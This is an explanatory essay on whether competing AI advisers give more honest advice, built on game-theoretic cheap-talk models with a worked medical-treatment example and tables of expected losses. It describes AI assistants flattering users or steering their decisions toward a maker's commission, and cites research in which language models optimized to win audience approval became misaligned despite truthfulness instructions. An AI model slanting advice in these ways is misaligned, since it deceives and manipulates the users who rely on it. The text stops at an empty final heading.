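# Does competition between AI advisers make their advice more honest?

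## What would it mean for competition to discipline a biased adviser?

People who don't know enough to make a decision often turn to an adviser who does, such as a doctor, a stockbroker or, increasingly, an AI assistant. Economists study this as strategic communication, in which an informed adviser (the sender) talks to an uninformed user (the receiver), who then makes a decision that affects them both. The adviser may gain from a decision that isn't best for the user, and may slant the advice accordingly. An old remedy is to ask more than one adviser. This is easy to do with AI assistants now that several companies sell them, but whether it works depends on what the advisers want and what they are competing for.

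Suppose a woman with back pain asks an AI assistant how many sessions of a treatment to book, from none to 40. The assistant draws on her medical notes and the clinical trials, so it can estimate better than she can how many sessions would help her most. Its maker could profit in two ways. It might earn a commission from the clinic on every session she books, and so gain when the assistant recommends more sessions. Or it might earn only her subscription, and so gain when she likes the answer enough to come back.

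Slanting the advice to earn the commission is steering, which means moving the user's decision toward what benefits the adviser or its maker. Slanting it to keep her subscription is sycophancy, or flattery, which means leaning toward what the user already believes or wants to hear. Du and Xie (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define AI sycophancy by the behavior alone, as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts, whether about facts, judgments or feelings. The motive can vary. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that gets no reward for agreement and only wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by pulling some answers toward what users already think. If users check all answers at the same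 rate, it does best by pushing answers away from their beliefs.

A commission slants advice toward more sessions for every patient, and a patient who knows about the commission can allow for it. Flattery slants advice toward what each patient already wants, which is less treatment for someone who dreads it and more for someone who is keen on it. Two flattering assistants from rival companies will therefore slant the same way for the same patient, and their agreement should reassure her less than it probably does.

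### Competing over the decision and competing for custom

"Competition between advisers" can also mean two things. One is competition over the decision, in which the user hears several advisers who care about what she decides, and each tries to steer her toward the decision it prefers. For example, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies whether a user who talks to many AI assistants, whose makers' goals all differ from hers, can do as well as she would with one perfectly aligned assistant.

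In the other case, each adviser wants to be the one she picks and cares little or not at all about what she does afterwards. El and Zou (2025) study this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They optimized language models to succeed in settings where sellers, election candidates and social media influencers compete for an audience's approval, and the models became misaligned even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

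There is no reason to expect both kinds of competition to have the same effect. When advisers compete to influence a user's decision, she gets a second source, which may have an interest in contradicting the first. When they compete for her business, they offer whatever makes her choose them. That will be accurate advice only if she can recognize accuracy when she chooses, or find out later and switch. Flattery won't necessarily win her business either. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated a more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable.

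Real companies can be in both contests at once. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give AI providers goals about what users do, but let users choose which model to consult. A provider in that setting wants to be chosen because its model can't influence users who don't consult it. The back-pain patient's assistant might likewise have to please her before it can sell her anything.

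### The terms

In the example, the *state* is the number of sessions that would do the patient most good. She needs to know this number, and the assistant has information about it. The *bias* is the gap between this number and the number the adviser wants her to book. Two advisers have *like biases* if both want her to book too many sessions, and *opposing biases* if one wants too many and the other wants too few, perhaps because an insurer pays for the second adviser.

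How much an adviser can convey also depends on the rules of the conversation. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) sorts the main economic models by whether the adviser can misreport what it knows and whether it can commit beforehand to a way of reporting. In *cheap talk*, a message carries no direct penalty, cannot be checked and binds nobody, so the assistant can name any number it likes. Under *verifiable disclosure*, the assistant may hide an unfavorable trial from the patient but cannot invent a favorable one. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the assistant's maker commits, before the assistant has seen the patient's case, to a rule for what the assistant will reveal, such as recommending treatment to everyone the treatment would help and to a third of those it would not. The patient knows the rule when she hears the recommendation.

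Researchers disagree about which of these fits an AI assistant. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue for cheap talk, because a language model answers after seeing the question and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. Collina and colleagues instead assume that providers commit to conversational policies in advance. This assumption has some merit, since a company trains a model once and then deploys it to everybody. But commitment helps users only if they know the policy, and few could say what policy their assistant follows, so cheap talk is the more cautious starting point.

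An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here, the assistant's strategy is how it answers, and the patient's is how she interprets those answers. *Full revelation* means that she learns the state exactly and so books exactly the right number of sessions.

### How much one biased adviser reveals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of a single adviser. A scale from 0 to 1 represents the 40 sessions, so 0.5 stands for 20 sessions. The state s is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The assistant knows s and sends the patient a message, and she then chooses a. Her loss is (a − s)², which is lowest when a equals s and rises disproportionately with larger errors. The assistant's loss is (a − s − b)², which is lowest when a equals s + b. Both sides know the bias b. With a bias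 of 1/40, the assistant's loss is lowest at one session more than is best for the patient. Its maker profits from commission, but a grossly overtreated patient complains and leaves.

Even this small bias keeps the patient from relying on exact advice. Suppose the right number is 16 and the assistant would like her to book 17. If she took its word, it would say 17. She knows about the commission, so she subtracts one, and the assistant, expecting this, says 18. Farrell and Rabin (1996) state in *Cheap Talk* that whatever amount c the listener takes off, the speaker can add c on top of b, so no fixed discount solves the problem. Even an honest assistant's advice would become less useful, because the patient cannot tell its "16" from an inflated one.

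Farrell and Rabin point out that concluding from this that talk is worthless wrongly assumes that a message must have a precise meaning. Suppose instead that the patient sorts every answer into one of four ranges: fewer than 4 sessions, 4 to 12, 12 to 24, or more than 24. She then books the midpoint of that range, which is 2, 8, 18 or 32 sessions. The assistant that wants her to book 17 can say "12 to 24" and get 18. It tells the truth because the only exaggeration available, "more than 24", would get 32. Vague statements can remain credible because even the smallest exaggeration would lead her to book far more sessions than the assistant wants.

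The same mechanism can make exact statements credible when the possible states are far apart. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives an example with states at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Full revelation fails there at a bias of 3/16, because an adviser in state 0 would rather claim the state is 1/4, but it would be possible with a small enough bias. On a continuous scale, an adviser can always claim a slightly higher number, so full revelation fails at any bias above zero.

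The boundaries at 4, 12 and 24 are not arbitrary. Call the break points t₁, t₂ and so on, with 0 and 1 at the ends. When the state sits exactly on a break point tⱼ, the adviser must be indifferent between the statement below and the statement above; otherwise it would misreport states close to the boundary. Its preferred decision, tⱼ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tⱼ + b = ½ × [(tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2 + (tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/2]

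Rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Low reports can be fairly precise because they run against the adviser's interest, while high reports are what it would like to say anyway and carry less information. If there are N intervals, their lengths add up to 1 only if the lowest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). That length has to be positive, which puts a ceiling on N.

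For b = 1/40, there can be at most four intervals. The lowest has length 1/4 − 3/20 = 0.1, and the others have lengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The break points are therefore 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, or 4, 12 and 24 sessions. We can check the break point at 12 sessions, where the adviser wants 13. That is five more than 8 and five fewer than 18, the midpoints of the intervals on either side.

The patient's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, because a state spread evenly over an interval of length L has variance L²/12 and falls in that interval with probability L. Here the loss is 0.1/12, or 0.0083, and its square root gives a typical error of between three and four sessions. For b = 1/9, a bias of about four and a half sessions, only two intervals fit. The single break point is 5/18, about 11 sessions, and the expected loss is 0.0332, a typical error of about seven sessions. With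 no advice, she would book 20 sessions and expect a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) uses biases of 1/40 and 1/9 as its running example. The table compares them with two cases from Hasani Balyani and colleagues and with the point at which communication stops.

| Bias b | Bias in sessions | Intervals | Break points | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
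| 0.01 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 1/40 | 1 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 |
| 0.08 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 1/9 | 4.4 | 2 | 5/18 | 0.0332 |
| 1/4 or more | 10 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

These are best cases, because there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the ceiling, including one in which the adviser babbles and the user ignores it. Economists usually concentrate on the most informative equilibrium, partly because both parties prefer it in this setting. Wolitzky describes a further argument for this choice, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel. An adviser known to push upward should be believed when it admits that the state is as low as possible. In the uniform-quadratic case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals leaves the adviser with nothing to gain from such an admission.

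The adviser's bias deprives the patient of information, but it doesn't lead her to book too many sessions on average, because she books the midpoint of whatever interval she hears. The adviser is worse off too, since its expected loss equals hers plus b², whereas under full revelation it would lose only b². Both would be better off if the adviser could commit to telling the truth, but under cheap talk it can't. All this assumes that the patient is wary of the adviser's bias. Fréchette and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work on cheap talk in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts and receivers trusted them too much. A patient who takes an inflated number at face value does book too many sessions, and the model's figures don't capture her loss.

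Some common interest is also essential. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) lists it as a necessary condition, along with the adviser wanting different decisions in different states. If the clinic's commission made the maker want all 40 sessions for every patient, the assistant would tell every patient the same thing, and they would learn nothing. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid post whatever her ability, so the employer has no reason to believe anything she says about her ability.

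Today's language models do not behave like the adviser in this model, at least when researchers only give them its payoffs. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule and asked for one message to the receiver, in 39,569 calls across all versions of the experiment. Without further instruction, the models generally reported the state plus their bias. With a bias of b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows this can subtract b to recover the state. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, some could state the right ones (Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of messages), but this usually lowered their payoff because the simulated receiver had already learned to correct for each model's way of reporting.

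I would be a mistake to read much reassurance into this.

In such a market, the maker chooses strategically what to train the assistant to say, but the experiment did not train any model to earn a commission. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that vagueness brought no advantage in their setting, so the results do not show what the models would do where it did.

### The standard for discipline

The experiment also shows why literal honesty is a poor measure of good advice, which should help the patient decide well. An assistant that says "12 to 24 sessions" when the answer is 16 is telling the truth but leaving out most of the useful information. The models that reported the state plus their bias said something false nearly every time, but a reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the exact state.

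Competition disciplines advisers if the user decides better with several of them than she would with the best one alone. The comparison has to be with the best because she could always listen to that adviser and ignore the rest. Suppose she can consult one assistant with a bias of 1/40 and another with a bias of 1/9. Her expected loss would be 0.0083 with only the first and 0.0332 with only the second, so she would pick the first. Adding the second counts as discipline only if it brings her loss below 0.0083. The same test applies to assistants competing for her subscription, however much she likes their answers. Krishna and Morgan use a two-expert game to study whether adding a second, more biased adviser can meet this test.

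## When do two rival experts reveal more than one?

In Krishna and Morgan's game, both advisers know the state exactly, and everyone knows both advisers' biases. The first adviser speaks publicly, the second hears that advice and then gives its own, and the user decides. The second adviser knows nothing that the first doesn't, so it would be useless if the first were honest. The user can gain from hearing both only if each changes what the other is willing to say.

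### Two advisers who push the same way

Suppose the back-pain patient consults both the assistant with a bias of 1/40, which favors one session too many, and the assistant with a bias of 1/9, which favors between four and five too many. She could follow the lower of their two numbers. If the right number is 16 and both say 16, neither assistant can gain by changing its answer alone. A higher number would have no effect, because she follows the lower one. A lower number would make her book fewer than 16 sessions, when both assistants favor more than 16. Krishna and Morgan confirm that truth-telling is an equilibrium under this rule.

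Truth-telling is stable only if the second assistant would correct an exaggeration by the first. But the second assistant hears the first before it answers, and by then it would rather agree. If the first says 17, the second can say 16 and bring the patient back to the right number, or it can also say 17. Because it would like her to book more than 20, it says 17. The first assistant can predict this, so it exaggerates.

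Economists rule out such empty threats with a stricter standard, the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It requires each party to respond as well as it can, even to a message that nobody sends in equilibrium, and the user to base her beliefs on the advisers' strategies wherever those strategies allow it. Krishna and Morgan prove that their game has no perfect Bayesian equilibrium with full revelation, whichever way the two advisers are biased.

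When both advisers are biased in the same direction, the patient again learns only which of a limited set of ranges contains the right number. If two of the decisions she might take were very close together, the lower one would sometimes be right for her while both advisers preferred the higher. The first adviser could then claim the higher number, knowing that the second would back it up.

Even so, the second adviser can sometimes keep the first in line. Krishna and Morgan construct an equilibrium for these same two biases with boundaries at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180 of the scale, or about 0.2, 4.9 and 13.6 sessions. The patient books the midpoint of whichever range she hears, which is about 0.1, 2.6, 9.2 or 26.8 sessions. (Fractions of a session are an artifact of the continuous scale.)

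At the lowest boundary, the threat of an objection keeps the milder assistant from understating a patient's needs. Suppose a patient needs slightly more than 0.2 sessions and books 2.6 in this equilibrium. The milder assistant would like her to book about 1.2, which is closer to 0.1 than to 2.6, so on its own it would understate her needs. But if it suggests 0.1, the other assistant can object, and she then books 9.2. The more biased assistant would object, because it would like her to book about 4.7, and for any patient above the boundary its preferred number is closer to 9.2 than to 0.1. The milder assistant much prefers 2.6 to 9.2, so it doesn't understate. A single adviser would cross any boundary it wanted to, because no rival could object.

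The patient nevertheless ends up worse informed. The four ranges have lengths of 1/180, 21/180, 39/180 and 119/180, so her expected loss is about 0.025, compared with 0.0083 with the milder assistant alone. Her typical error rises from under four sessions to more than six. Krishna and Morgan also find the best of the equilibria that have three boundaries and in which both assistants' messages matter. Its loss is hardly lower, at 0.0247.

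The damage comes from the boundary at 13.6 sessions, where the more biased assistant has to be indifferent. As with a single adviser, each range is longer than the one before it by four times the bias, in this case the bias of the adviser who is indifferent at the boundary between them. The increase is 4 sessions for the milder assistant and almost 18 for the other. Everything from 13.6 to 40 sessions therefore falls into one range, which the milder assistant alone would have divided at 24.

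Krishna and Morgan prove that if one adviser is biased upward, adding another whose upward bias is at least as large never gives the user more information than the first would give alone. Their proof uses the uniform-quadratic model and covers equilibria in which a higher state never leads to a lower decision. Before learning the state, even the more biased adviser would prefer the user to consult only the less biased one, because imprecise decisions hurt both advisers.

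Consulting the assistants in secret would help the patient only slightly. If neither knew about the other, each would answer as if it were her only source, and she could combine the milder assistant's boundaries at 4, 12 and 24 sessions with the more biased assistant's single boundary at about 11. Her expected loss would fall only from 0.0083 to 0.0081. Even this small gain disappears if the milder assistant finds out. If she needs exactly 4 sessions, that assistant would like her to book 5. As her only source, it is indifferent between getting her to book 2 and 8. With the extra boundary, the higher answer leads her to book about 7.6 instead of 8, which is closer to 5 than 2 is, so the assistant now exaggerates.

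### Two advisers who pull in opposite directions

Now an insurer's assistant, which is biased toward too few sessions, speaks to the patient first. The clinic's assistant, which is biased toward one session too many, speaks second. Her rule is to book the clinic's number if it is at least two sessions higher than the insurer's, and the insurer's number otherwise. The two-session margin is twice the bias of the assistant that speaks second.

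Suppose the right number is 16 and the insurer's assistant says so. The clinic's assistant wants her to book 17, but the lowest number that would override 16 is 18, which is just as far from 17, so it gains nothing by objecting. If the insurer's assistant says 15 instead, the clinic's assistant can say 17 and get exactly what it wants. If the insurer's assistant says 15.5, the clinic's assistant has to say at least 17.5, which is still much closer to 17 than 15.5 is. The insurer's assistant wants fewer than 16 sessions, but any understatement leads to more than 16. It has no reason to overstate either, so it tells the truth.

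This works whenever the right number of sessions is 38 or lower. Above 38, punishing an understatement would require the patient to book more than 40 sessions, which she would never do because she knows the right number can't exceed 40. She learns only that the right number is between 38 and 40, so she books 39. Her expected loss is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0083 if she heard only the clinic's assistant.

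In general, if the second adviser has an upward bias of b, the user learns the state exactly up to 1 − 2b, and above that point learns only that the state is higher. The size of the first adviser's bias doesn't matter as long as it is downward. The user should therefore hear the less biased adviser last. Krishna and Morgan show that the exact range always extends beyond the last boundary the second adviser would have drawn alone, so consulting both in this order is always better for the user than consulting the best single adviser. Both advisers also prefer this outcome to the one in which the user consults only the second.

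Two advisers can be useful together even when each would be useless alone. In an example from Krishna and Morgan, the first adviser has a bias of −1/2 and the second has a bias of 1/3. Neither would reveal anything if consulted alone, but when the user hears them in that order, they reveal every state in the lowest third of the scale, and the user's expected loss drops from 0.0833 to 0.0247.

The same example fails if the advisers swap places. Krishna and Morgan use "extremist" for an adviser with a bias of 1/2 or more, here 20 sessions. An upward extremist prefers the top of the scale to the right decision in every state. The user could make it indifferent about objecting only by threatening a decision beyond the top of the scale, whatever the state. An extremist therefore can't go second, though it can go first. If both advisers are extremists, no order works and the user learns nothing.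 Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect, after a television program that set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger.

In the published 2001 version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan show that a rebuttal can remove the remaining gap when the biases are opposed, because each order of speaking works at a different end of the scale. When the clinic's assistant speaks last, the patient learns every state up to 38 sessions. By the same argument in reverse, when the insurer's assistant speaks last and wants her to book four sessions too few, she learns every state from 8 upward.

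A debate with three turns can combine the two orders. The insurer's assistant opens by either naming a number up to 20 or saying that the answer is above 20. If it names a number, the clinic's assistant may object under the rule already described. If it says "above 20", the clinic's assistant names a number, and the insurer's assistant may reply with a number at least eight sessions lower. If it does, the patient follows the lower number.

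The insurer's assistant gains nothing by opening in the wrong half. If the answer is 25 and it claims 18, the clinic's assistant objects and gets 26. If the answer is 16 and it says "above 20", the clinic's assistant can still name 16. The patient learns the exact number in every state.

This construction works only if the two exact ranges together cover the whole scale, which they do if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than 20 sessions. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) likewise describes Krishna and Morgan's rebuttal protocol as fully revealing if the advisers are sufficiently aligned. In that paper's own model, where misreporting is costly, communication is efficient without rebuttals, even if the advisers want the same decision in every state. Cheap talk has no such cost, which is why the order and number of turns matter so much.

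### Answering at the same time

A patient who types the same question into two windows gets two independent answers. The second assistant can't go along with the first one's exaggeration, so the rule of believing the lower number works after all. Krishna and Morgan note that with simultaneous advice, the most informative equilibrium is full revelation. When both advisers push the same way, a second adviser that would be worthless after hearing the first can therefore complete the user's knowledge by answering independently.

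Eső and Fong (2008), in *Wait and See*, obtain full revelation in a different way. Their user can choose when to decide, and delay is wasteful. If the advisers have the same knowledge of the state, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal it at once, whatever the size and direction of their biases. Krishna and Morgan's negative result for biases in the same direction thus depends on each adviser speaking once, in turn, before the user decides.

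In 1989 the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modeled a legislature that hears simultaneously from two committees with equal and opposite biases. The outcome depends on what the legislature believes when the committees disagree, as Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the legislature learns nothing from a disagreement and chooses the middle of the scale. This is enough to keep the committees honest when the true state is far from the middle, because that choice would suit neither of them.

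Suppose the clinic's assistant wants the patient to book four more sessions than she needs, and the insurer's assistant wants four fewer. If she needs 8, the clinic's assistant wants 12. Agreeing on 8 gives it four fewer than it wants, but if the assistants disagree, the patient books 20, which is eight too many even for the clinic's assistant, so it tells the truth. If she needs 14, it wants 18, so it prefers the 20 she books after a disagreement to the 14 she would book if they agreed. Honest reporting breaks down when the right number is between 12 and 28, and the patient books 20 throughout that range. Her expected loss is 16b³/3, where b is the size of each assistant's bias as a fraction of the scale. Once the biases reach 10 sessions each, the range covers the whole scale and she learns nothing from the assistants.

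Krishna and Morgan analyze the same legislature in a companion paper, *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), and show that the two advisers can fully reveal what they know. In their construction, when the advisers disagree, the user makes a decision that depends on what each one said, chosen so that neither could gain by causing the disagreement. This works for biases of up to a quarter of the scale. The table shows the user's expected loss under each arrangement when the two biases are equal and opposite.

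| Arrangement | Biases of 4 sessions | Biases of 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser alone | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Two at once, user ignores disagreements | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Two in turn, one round | 0.0007 | 0.0053 |
| Two in turn, with a rebuttal | 0 | 0 |
| Two at once, user punishes disagreements | 0 | 0 |

Opposing advisers beat a single one in every row, but how much they help depends heavily on how the user treats a disagreement. The second and last rows describe the same game with the same advisers, but with biases of 8 sessions, the user avoids less than a third of the loss she would have with one adviser in one row and all of it in the other.

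### What the user has to know and believe

All these rules require the user to know the biases. The patient's margin of two sessions was right because the clinic's assistant wanted one session too many. Suppose it wants four too many. When the answer is 16 and the insurer's assistant says 16, the clinic's assistant can name 20, which clears the margin, and get the number it wants. Overestimating the bias also hurts the patient. If she believes the bias is four sessions when it is only one, she sets a margin of eight. The insurer's assistant can then say 13 when the answer is 16. The clinic's assistant wants 17 and would have to name 21 to override 13. Both numbers are four sessions from 17, so it gains nothing by overriding and the understatement stands.

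When biases are private, a second adviser helps in some models but not always in others. Li's *Advice from Multiple Experts* studies an example with two perfectly informed experts, each of whom knows only its own bias. In that example, consulting both is better than consulting one, and simultaneous advice is more efficient than sequential advice. In Karakoç's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, the experts are only partly informed and are either moderately or extremely biased. A user who is worried enough about taking advice from an extreme expert may do better with one expert than with two. Karakoç's model seems closer to the position of someone who can't tell what an assistant's maker earns from her decision.

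She must also settle on a helpful equilibrium, because babbling remains possible with two advisers, as it was with one. Krishna and Morgan suggest thinking of the user as choosing a language by announcing how she will interpret every pair of messages. The patient could tell both assistants about her two-session margin. But the announcement doesn't bind her, so it works only if the assistants expect her to interpret their messages as she said she would.

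Suppose the insurer's assistant says 15 and the clinic's says 17. Under the rule, she concludes that the answer is 17. But she knows the clinic's assistant wants one session too many, so she might well suspect that the answer is 16. If she books 16, the insurer's assistant loses nothing by understating, and the threat that kept it honest is gone. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows her to believe 17 only because the assistants never disagree this way in equilibrium, so it places almost no restrictions on what she believes if they do.

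Battaglini and colleagues have a similar reservation about the punishments that Krishna and Morgan use for simultaneous advice. They find them appealing in theory, but so complicated that they seem unlikely to describe how people behave. Gilligan and Krehbiel's assumption is simpler, though it means the user ignores two messages that probably contain some information. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, where users punish disagreements optimally, the size of the advisers' biases shouldn't matter up to a quarter of the scale. But when Battaglini and colleagues had students play the game for money, the decision-makers earned significantly less when the biases were larger, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predict.

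Assuming that both advisers know exactly the same thing makes a second opinion look less useful than it often is, because real advisers have different evidence. A second assistant with the same commission might know of a clinical trial that the first has missed, and Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that their model leaves out this reason for consulting another adviser. But the assumption also makes full revelation look easier than it is. If both advisers see the state perfectly, any disagreement proves that at least one of them has lied, whereas advisers who can make honest mistakes may disagree without lying.

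The rule of believing the lower number fails if the assistants make even tiny errors. Suppose each assistant's estimate is off by a small random amount, so that the two reports almost never match. An assistant that adds a little to its estimate changes the patient's decision only when its report is the lower one, and then the decision moves in the direction it favors. Both assistants therefore inflate their numbers. Krishna and Morgan report that full revelation under simultaneous advice is no longer an equilibrium once the experts' observations contain any noise.

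Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, considers only equilibria that survive every kind of small error in what the advisers observe. In these equilibria, advice only narrows the truth to a range, as it does with a single adviser. Only one adviser changes its message at each boundary between ranges, so the advisers never have to switch at exactly the same point. If all the advisers are biased in the same direction, the user does best when only the least biased one says anything informative. Krishna and Morgan's result for like biases therefore also holds when the advisers report simultaneously, and the apparent benefit of keeping the two assistants apart is fragile.

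Opposing advisers still help. Going up the scale, the ranges still grow where the upward-biased adviser sets the boundary, but where the downward-biased adviser sets it, they shrink by four times that adviser's bias. The increases and decreases can offset each other, so no range has to become very long. In one of Lu's examples, one adviser wants 3 sessions too many and the other 2.1 too few. The best such equilibrium has five ranges and an expected loss of 0.0083. The milder adviser alone could support only three ranges, with an expected loss of 0.0166.

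Halving the loss is a substantial gain, but it falls far short of full revelation. Smaller biases also don't always help the user. If the second adviser's bias shrinks from 2.1 sessions to 2, the user's best outcome becomes very slightly worse, because the fifth range no longer fits. When the scale is very long compared with the biases, this irregularity disappears, and the best pair is the least biased adviser on each side. Consulting more advisers than these two adds little, since it can at most halve the length of the longest range.

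## Can two biased experts reveal everything when a question has several sides?

So far the patient has had to choose only one number. Suppose she now has to choose both how many treatment sessions and how many exercise classes to book. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that when a decision has two or more dimensions and two experts both know the state, then for almost any pair of biases, however large, there is an equilibrium in which the experts fully reveal the state.

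An adviser who is biased about one side of a question may be neutral about another. Battaglini (1999), a working paper, opens with the Clean Air Act, which the US House of Representatives discussed in 1977. The car industry and the environmentalists both knew more than the House about the law's likely effects, and both had strong biases, but on different sides of the question. Together they conveyed a good deal of information. The example fits the theory only loosely, because each lobby presented evidence on the side it cared about, whereas in Battaglini's equilibrium the House would rely on each lobby for the side on which that lobby had nothing to gain.

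### Asking each adviser about the other's commission

Suppose a clinic's assistant earns a commission on treatment sessions only, while a hospital's assistant earns the same commission on treatment sessions and exercise classes. The patient asks the clinic's assistant how many sessions and classes she needs in total. She asks the hospital's assistant how many of these should be treatment sessions. She then books that many treatment sessions and makes up the rest of the total with classes.

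If the clinic's assistant inflates the total, she books more classes, which earn it nothing. If the hospital's assistant inflates the treatment, she books correspondingly fewer classes, so its commission stays the same. Each assistant's answer sets the quantity that the other would gain by raising.

To see this in the model, keep the scale on which 1 stands for 40 sessions, and write the state as s = (s₁, s₂), with treatment first and classes second. The patient's decision is a = (a₁, a₂), and her loss is the squared distance between a and s. An adviser's bias b is now an arrow from the plan that is best for her to the plan the adviser would prefer. If d = a − s is the error in her decision, the adviser's loss is

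|d − b|² = |d|² − 2(d₁b₁ + d₂b₂) + |b|²

The middle term is zero whenever d is at right angles to b. The adviser's loss is then |d|² + |b|². Since it can't change |b|², its loss along that direction is smallest when the error is zero, just as hers is.

The clinic's assistant has a bias of (1, 0), so it has no quarrel with her along (0, 1), which means more or fewer classes with treatment unchanged. The hospital's assistant has a bias of (1, 1), so it has no quarrel along (1, −1), which means swapping classes for treatment sessions. These two directions don't lie on the same line, so there is exactly one way to reach any plan by combining them:

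(s₁, s₂) = (s₁ + s₂) × (0, 1) + s₁ × (1, −1)

The clinic's assistant reports the first multiplier, which is the total. The hospital's assistant reports the second, which is the treatment.

Suppose the right plan is 12 treatment sessions and 28 classes, or (0.3, 0.7). The truthful reports are 1.0 and 0.3. The clinic's assistant would prefer (1.3, 0.7), so the right plan's squared distance from that ideal is 1. If the assistant reports 1.2 instead of 1.0, she books (0.3, 0.9), and the squared distance rises to 1.04. The table shows this and some other misreports.

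| Clinic's report (total) | Hospital's report (treatment) | Plan she books | Clinic's assistant's loss | Hospital's assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.7) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.9) | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.68 | 2.08 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | (1.3, 0.7) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An assistant that misreports alone hurts itself and helps the other one. In the last row both exaggerate and both gain, so they might collude. But if the clinic's assistant kept to the agreement and reported 2.0, the hospital's assistant would do better by reporting 0.8 than the agreed 1.3. Battaglini proves that with quadratic losses no such agreement can last unless it is binding.

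The size of the biases does not affect how much the lie increases the assistant's loss. If both biases were ten times larger, the clinic's assistant would have a loss of 100 when it told the truth and 100.04 when it reported 1.2. The increase would still be 0.04, the same as for an adviser with no bias.

Both assistants want more treatment, but the patient still learns exactly how much she needs. When treatment was the only question, two advisers biased in the same direction could reveal everything only if the patient believed the lower number, and even tiny errors could make that rule fail. Here the two reports can't conflict, because any total and any treatment number together describe a plan, as long as negative numbers are allowed.

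She does need both advisers. *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin) finds that extra dimensions don't make advice from a single expert with a large bias credible, except under knife-edge assumptions. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) explains that talk about one dimension often reveals something about another. Suppose patients who need mostly treatment also tend to need more care overall. If the hospital's assistant is her only source, its answer about the split affects how much she books in total, so it has a reason to slant that answer. With two assistants, the clinic's answer settles the total. A lone expert can still be of some use. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) shows that under fairly simple conditions an expert can credibly rank several issues, even if it couldn't speak credibly about any one of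 them alone.

### When some plans are impossible

Battaglini assumes that the state can take any value, but the patient can't attend a negative number of classes. If the clinic's assistant says that she needs 8 sessions and classes in total, and the hospital's assistant says that she needs 12 treatment sessions, no plan fits both answers. She knows that at least one assistant has lied, but not which.

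Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate the problem with a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker would let the right-wing analyst set the education budget and the left-wing analyst set the military one. But the two figures might add up to more than the whole budget, so she needs a response that would make either analyst regret having lied. In this case, she can give everything to healthcare.

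Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the set of possible states is bounded, full revelation is possible for biases of every size only if some point in the set is worst for both advisers. Suppose the patient can book from 0 to 40 of each item. Booking nothing is the worst outcome for both the clinic's assistant and the hospital's, so they will tell the truth if she threatens to book nothing whenever they contradict each other.

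Full revelation fails if the two advisers are instead an assistant that wants 24 more of each item and an insurer's assistant that wants one treatment session fewer. The first assistant would prefer any plan to none for a patient who needs nothing, so the only way to keep it honest is to book nothing whenever the insurer's assistant says that nothing is needed. But then the insurer's assistant will also say this about a patient who needs very little. Opposing biases, which helped when advisers spoke in turn about a single number, are an obstacle here. Ambrus and Takahashi also show that, under mild conditions, some information still gets through however large the biases are, unless they point in exactly opposite directions.

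The limits matter less when the biases are small. If the possible states form a disc, an equilibrium can reveal everything as long as neither bias is longer than the radius. But that equilibrium may depend on drastic punishments, such as booking nothing because two reports differ by one session. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore consider equilibria in which a tiny disagreement changes the decision only slightly. In a two-dimensional set with a smooth edge, such as the disc, no such equilibrium reveals everything unless both biases point the same way, however small the biases are.

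### When the patient doesn't know the biases

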